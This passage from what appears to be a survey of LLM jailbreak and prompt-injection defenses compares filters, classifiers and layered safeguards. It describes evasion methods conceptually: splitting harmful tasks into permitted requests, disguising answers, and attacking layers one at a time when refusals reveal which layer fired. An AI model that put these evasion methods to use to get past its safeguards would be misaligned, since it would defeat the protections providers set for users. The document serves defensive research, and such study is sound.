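| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, where the researchers had set the limit to save computation. Their conference abstract for *Adaptive Adversaries* gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. However, the contrast is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. Other tasks might show a smaller difference.

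More attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, every attacker had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins were doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 to none is still a large difference. Running a fixed list of attacks 15 times would have missed nearly all of these failures.

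The defender's memory had the opposite effect. In another test, attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the defender forgot each attempt and 31% when it remembered them. A service might gain some protection by keeping track of a user across conversations. Otherwise, the attacker can clear the defender's memory by opening a new conversation.

The choice of attacker also affected the results. Opus won 53 of its 315 contests attacking, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17. Researchers using only GPT-5.4 would have seen less than a third as many failures as with Opus, and would have thought all three defenders safer than they were. Some of the difference may come from models refusing to write attacks, a limitation human attackers don't share.

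A good average can also hide an attack that a defense doesn't stop. Jain, Hartmann and Li added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker pretended to have authority, successes fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In a scenario where the attacker tried to extract an earlier user's password, successes stayed at 18 out of 45. The paragraph addressed forged authority but not password extraction, yet the average makes it look moderately effective against every attack.

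### Grading by refusal phrases

Many early tests counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a phrase from a list of stock refusals. Zhu and colleagues checked this method by labeling 600 answers by hand. The method overstated attack success by 10% on Vicuna, 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4, mainly because models sometimes refused in words not on the list or went off topic. They considered this acceptable for a quick test, provided the list suited the model.

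The error made attacks look stronger, so it can't explain why early results made the defenses look better than they were. It becomes more serious when a defense changes how the model writes. A designer could get a perfect score by training the model to begin every answer with an apology, whatever came next. Kim and colleagues call such tests easy to game for this reason.

Even more careful checks can miss failures. In several of their scenarios, Jain, Hartmann and Li did not count protected information that appeared next to refusal wording. In one, the list of refusal words matched part of the protected email address, so the program could count a leak as a refusal. When they searched the entire output instead, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152 out of 945. Some of the additional cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the higher figure probably overstates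 the leaks. But the change reversed the order of the two best defenders. Opus had 25 failures to GPT-5.4's 30 under the narrower check, and 48 to 34 under the broader one.

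## What separates a patch from a method

A patch stops the attacks its designers knew about and fails when an attacker changes some feature the attack doesn't need. A method keeps working against attackers who know about it, at least within limits its designers have stated. In 2023 the two were hard to tell apart because most new defenses did well against GCG. Five questions, synthesized from the evidence on the defenses described so far, would have helped distinguish them. No single paper proposes all five together.

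### Five questions

The most useful test of a defense is whether it relies on something the attack can't do without. Gibberish was a by-product. Boreiko and colleagues removed most of it from an attack similar to GCG, and the attack still succeeded almost as often. But someone who wants instructions for a crime has to receive them in some form. Designers can check whether an attack needs a feature by looking for a jailbreak that lacks it. They would have found one without gibberish immediately, since people were already sharing jailbreaks written in ordinary English.

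Designers should also state the attacker's access and budget, not only the form of the attack. If a defense claims to stop "suffix attacks", it is unclear what another form of attack would prove about it. Jain and colleagues expressed their hopes for simple defenses in terms of the attacker's computation, so Boreiko and colleagues could later check those hopes.

Someone must also have tried to break the defense. Running a published attack unchanged doesn't count, as the adaptive attack on erase-and-check showed. Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to spend time attacking their own defense by hand, because inventors are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also advise making it easy for outsiders to try, which matters because inventors may stop too early. RPO, for example, held up when its designers ran GCG against it but not when Nasr and colleagues did.

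A defense that people have tried to break should be judged by whether it still worked when they knew about it. MELON lost most of its remaining effectiveness once the attacker had read a description of it. A defense's success is always provisional, since a failed attack shows only that one team didn't find a way through.

Some attack will get through eventually, so a defense should come with a procedure its owner can rerun. A provider can retrain a classifier on new examples or, as in *Rapid Response*, have a model write new patterns from a single successful attack. The owner of a perplexity filter can only move the threshold, which does not help against fluent attacks.

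### The defenses compared

The table applies these questions to the defenses and to two contrast cases, output filtering and training against newly generated attacks. Under "access and budget", "no" means the designers tied their main claim to a kind of attack without specifying both the attacker's access and budget. The "who tried" column includes only attempts adapted to the defense, even if they were limited.

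| Defense | Relies on something the attack needs? | Access and budget stated? | Who tried to break it? | Works when known? | Can be rerun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | No | No | Others | No | Yes |
| Perplexity filter | No | Partly | Designers and others | No | No |
| Paraphrasing | No | Yes | Designers and others | No | No |
| Retokenization | No | Yes | Designers | Weak even when unknown | No |
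| SmoothLLM | No | No | Designers and others | No | No |
| Erase-and-check | Partly | Yes | Designers and others | Only within its limits | Partly |
| Semantic smoothing | No | No | Designers | Partly | Yes |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | No | No | Designers | Unconfirmed | No |
| Training on handwritten attacks | No | Yes | Nobody | Weak even when unknown | Yes |
| RPO | No | No | Designers and others | No | Yes |
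| Circuit Breakers | Partly | No | Designers and others | No | Partly |
| StruQ and MetaSecAlign | No | No | Others | No | Yes |
| Trained detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | No | No | Others | No | Yes |
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, example refusals) | No | No | Others | No | No |
| MELON | Partly | No | Others | No | No |
| Data Sentinel | No | No | Designers and others | No | Yes |
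| JBShield | Partly | No | Others | No | Partly |
| JBShield's proposed replacement | Partly | Partly | Designers | Mostly, so far | Unclear |
| Google's user instruction classifier | Yes | Partly | Google only | Mostly, so far | Unclear |
| Contrast: output filtering | Yes | Varies | Designers and others | Partly | Yes |
| Contrast: training against new attacks | Partly | Partly | Designers and others | Against similar attacks | Yes |

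Many of these entries are judgment calls. Circuit Breakers gets "partly" in the first column because an attacker does need harmful output, but doesn't need the model to represent it internally the way it did in the training data. MELON is similar, since an injection must make the agent act but doesn't have to make it act the same way in both runs. Erase-and-check is the hardest to classify. Its theorem covers every added string up to a certain length, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or resources, so it is a method for that narrow problem but not a defense against jailbreaks in general.

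No defense with a "no" in the first column has a clear "yes" under "works when known". This is weak support for the first question, because anyone writing such questions in 2026 already knows which defenses failed, so the pattern was bound to appear. A fair test would apply the questions to new defenses before anyone has attacked them.

The other columns separate the defenses less well. Jain and colleagues stated their attacker's budget clearly, but a plain-English instruction still defeated the paraphrasing defense. Stating limits makes a failure easier to recognize but doesn't strengthen the defense. Several defenses that can be retrained also failed completely, so a repeatable procedure helps only if the owner can run it faster than attackers find new openings, or if each opening does little harm in the meantime.

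Even the first question, whether an attack needs a given feature, is harder to answer than it seems. The answer depends on what attackers can do, and designers usually learn that from the next attack. In September 2023, gibberish looked unavoidable to someone who thought of jailbreaks as the output of GCG.

### Output filtering and training against new attacks

Output filtering arguably relies most directly on something the attacker needs, which is harmful output. A program could perfectly enforce a ban on the word "purple", but detecting most real harms requires a trained model, and the attacker then only needs harmful content that the model misses.

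Anthropic's earlier safeguards had this weakness because one classifier read the prompt and another read only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attackers scattered a request through a longer, harmless-looking text, while others got the model to disguise its answer. Some answers were impossible to interpret without seeing the prompt.

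The disguises made the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. A model this unreliable is much less useful to someone who needs accurate chemistry. But one attack lowered accuracy much more than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers can probably find others that lower it less.

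They responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, about half as many per query. The comparison is rough because the new system had only two cases, but the reasoning is sound, since a code name for a chemical is easier to spot next to the instruction that introduced it.

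In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice when they built a set of filters to test. They gave their output classifier only the answer, because text that fools a prompt classifier might also fool any other classifier that reads the prompt. A filter that reads more of the conversation can decode more disguises, but it is also exposed to more text written by the attacker. Google's user instruction classifier avoided this trade-off by relying on the user's request, but a jailbreak defense can't trust that request.

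Training against newly generated attacks has a different limit, because it protects only against the kinds of attack the search can find, as R2D2's results suggested. Anthropic widened the search when training classifiers to block harmful hacking, according to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026). Its staff collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers.

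Anthropic also has a test it can rerun on each new model. A language model plays the human attacker and may call the protected model up to 400 times. It gets feedback when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved a concrete goal. Before the September release, Anthropic dropped two tasks that no longer worked, added seven and reran the test on four models. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. This kind of test is far better than replaying a fixed collection of attacks. But if the attacker used for testing resembles the ones used for training, both may miss the same attacks, so there is good reason to hire outside testers too.

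### Classifiers trained from written rules

Some classifiers are built from a description of the harm instead of a collection of attacks. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what its models may help with, and generates training examples from it. The rules allow help with college chemistry, for example, but not with making certain chemical weapons. The first version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that red-teamers had spent about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts on a newer version and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the previous version's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up fewer than two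 vulnerabilities, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for that previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The latest published result is for Fable 5.1's hacking classifiers, which Anthropic modeled on the same approach. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on them without finding a universal jailbreak or completing an exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. It did report 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, much like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023. Even a classifier that enforced the rules perfectly would let these through, so a fix, if there is one, would have to change the rules or consider more than one request at a time.

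### The case for secrecy and added cost

The five questions follow the tradition of computer security, which assumes the attacker has full knowledge and plenty of computation. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that this standard is wrong for most language-model defenses. Several of the defenses they tested have since failed, but their argument doesn't depend on those defenses.

Jain and colleagues start from image research, where about a decade of work had not produced a neural network fully robust to white-box attacks, even when the attacker could change the picture only slightly. If every defense fails a white-box test, the test can't help a provider choose between them. They also point to commercial systems that are useful even though they would fail such a test, such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which owe much of their security to the secrecy of their models' parameters.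 An attacker who had a language model's parameters could also train the refusals away, so white-box jailbreaks matter less in practice than in research papers.

The effort an attack takes matters in a similar way, because most attackers eventually give up. Suppose a defense lets 1 attempt in 100 through, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who stops after 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting through, while one who makes 500 has a 99% chance. A researcher would be right to call this defense broken, but a provider that mostly sees casual users would still have good reason to keep it.

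Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense is not secure in the way a cipher is if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors. The filters in *STACK* show how little protection the need for that much computation can give. McKenzie and colleagues used 507 hours of processor time on high-end chips to develop their attack, which a cluster of 22 such chips would finish in a day. That is a lot of computation for a casual attacker, but very little for a criminal group or a government. An attacker also has to do this work only once if the result works on many requests.

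The evidence on secrecy is also mixed. Jain and colleagues note that researchers had broken image detectors whose parameters were hidden, but they left open whether attacks developed on a substitute would work against a hidden text defense. McKenzie and colleagues partly answered this with an attack they developed on a substitute set of filters. It succeeded on 33% of requests against the real set, compared with 71% for an attack that could query the real system. The 33% is probably somewhat high for a complete outsider, because the researchers used parts of the real system to choose among their candidate attacks. Hiding the filters therefore seems to have helped, cutting the success rate by at least half, but no provider would accept the remaining rate for a dangerous subject.

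The two groups are closer than the slogans suggest. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering heavy-handed on its own and wanted it as one part of a larger effort. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. They disagree mainly about what researchers may claim. A provider can sensibly deploy a filter that stops four in five casual attackers, but its designers shouldn't call the filter robust on the basis of that figure.

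It is also unclear that computation is the right thing to count. In an attack on deployed classifiers, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, got past Anthropic's rule-trained classifiers automatically for about $330 and past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. Anyone could afford that. But the attacks took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, after months of research by specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, and set off a large number of flags. The researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and they think ordinary accounts would probably have lost access. They also point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist people with less skill and smaller budgets. (They attacked the version in use in November 2025, which was probably not the one that Anthropic tried out on live traffic in December.)

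So for these systems the real obstacles were expertise and the risk of detection. Expertise stops being an obstacle once someone publishes a working attack, because others can copy it without understanding it. Davies and colleagues withheld some details for this reason. Once an attack is public, a provider needs to recognize copies quickly, which is the one thing blocklists and detectors trained on known attacks do well.

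Companies have begun to grade jailbreaks by obstacles of this kind. Quartz (2026) reports that after a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to assess a jailbreak and began work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The last two measure the attacker's effort, much as Jain and colleagues wanted. Such a scale might also settle arguments about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. However, a company that helps write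 the scale and then applies it to its own product has an interest in low scores.

### When layers multiply the cost

If no single defense is enough, a provider can use several. The 2025 guardrail survey *SoK* and many other papers treat combinations as normal, and some still include the filters of 2023. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes three layers. The first consists of perplexity checks, simple filters and input smoothing. The second is a form of training that discourages sudden changes in the model's internal state, and the third checks the output.

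The argument for layering filters is that their failure rates multiply if their mistakes are independent. If three such filters each let through 20% of attacks, an attack passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The attacker then needs about 125 attempts on average, compared with 5 against a single filter.

If three filters each let through 20% of attacks and all make the same mistakes, together they still let through 20%. The combined rate can be anything from zero to the rate of the strictest filter, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A perplexity filter, a blocklist of gibberish suffixes and retokenization all look for or disrupt the same kind of string. A fluent jailbreak with new wording can pass all three, because none of them responds to its meaning. Stacking these defenses adds very little protection against such an attack, but their false positives still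 accumulate. If each of three filters wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless prompts, together they block 3%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap in Anthropic's classifiers. They paired a classifier that reads the text of a conversation with either a smaller text classifier or a probe, which applies a simple formula to the protected model's internal signals. The smaller text classifier helped a little, and the probe helped a good deal more. The probe's scores also agreed less with the first classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The comparison used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, so it was a static test. Designers can still measure how closely a new layer's scores agree with the existing layer's before they add it.

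The combination also saves money. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses signals the model has already computed. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier safeguards. These savings also help robustness, since a provider that can't afford a defense will switch it off or apply it to fewer users.

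### One attack that passes every layer

An attacker who knows about the layers can look for an input that passes all of them. Nasr and colleagues say that their adaptive attacks still succeeded against several guardrails combined, and conclude that adding detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem.

*STACK* tests a layered defense in more detail. McKenzie and colleagues protected an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the strongest known attack they tried had a 0% success rate against their best combination of classifiers. A new attack designed for layered systems then succeeded on 71% of the requests. The researchers had let the classifiers refuse 15% of harmless prompts, far more than a commercial service could, which gave the defense an advantage. However, these were fairly small open models, and a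 company could train better classifiers.

The layers still helped. An attack has to get past the model and both classifiers at once, and those requirements conflict. This attack succeeded less often than the simpler attack had on the unprotected model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that layering works against most existing attacks and partly protects against theirs.

They also recommend hiding which layer blocked a prompt, because an attacker who knows can work on the layers one at a time. Suppose an attacker needs about 1,000 tries to find something that passes one filter and another 1,000 for a second. If each refusal shows which filter was responsible, the attacker can solve them separately in about 2,000 tries. If all refusals look alike, the attacker may have to find both solutions together, which could take up to 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, tries.

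In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's interface showed which component had refused, and that an outsider could infer this for GPT-5. They suggest making all refusals look the same, and running each prompt through every layer even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer refused. The second suggestion conflicts with current practice. The three-layer design in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* saves computation by rejecting a prompt at the first failed check, and Anthropic's cascade uses little computation largely because its second classifier rarely runs. A provider could perhaps delay early refusals instead, which would add little computation, but honest users whose prompts it had blocked by mistake would wait longer for the refusal.

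### Layers in deployed systems

Tests on commercial models in 2025 and 2026 suggest that layered safeguards stop most attacks but that determined experts still get through. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, making hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the paper concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than overall figures suggest. The requests covered ten categories of harm, and a low average across them can hide a high success rate in one category.

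Providers can add a layer that doesn't have to recognize a successful attack. Anthropic runs classifiers that block forbidden uses as they happen, then runs more powerful ones afterwards to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. The later check can take longer and use more compute because no user is waiting for it. Davies and colleagues think their automated attack is hard to stop by judging one exchange at a time, but that the hundreds of thousands of failed queries before it would stand out in an account's whole history. Participants in Anthropic's early public test of these classifiers held a little over 300,000 conversations in total, fewer than half the number of queries the automated attack made.

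This kind of monitoring makes different mistakes from a filter, as a new layer should. It also penalizes repeated attempts, which neither a perplexity filter nor a vote among altered copies can do. But an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, or develop most of the attack on other systems. McKenzie and colleagues point out that their attack, developed on substitute filters, needed only 40 queries to the real system for each request, and so would be less likely to attract attention.
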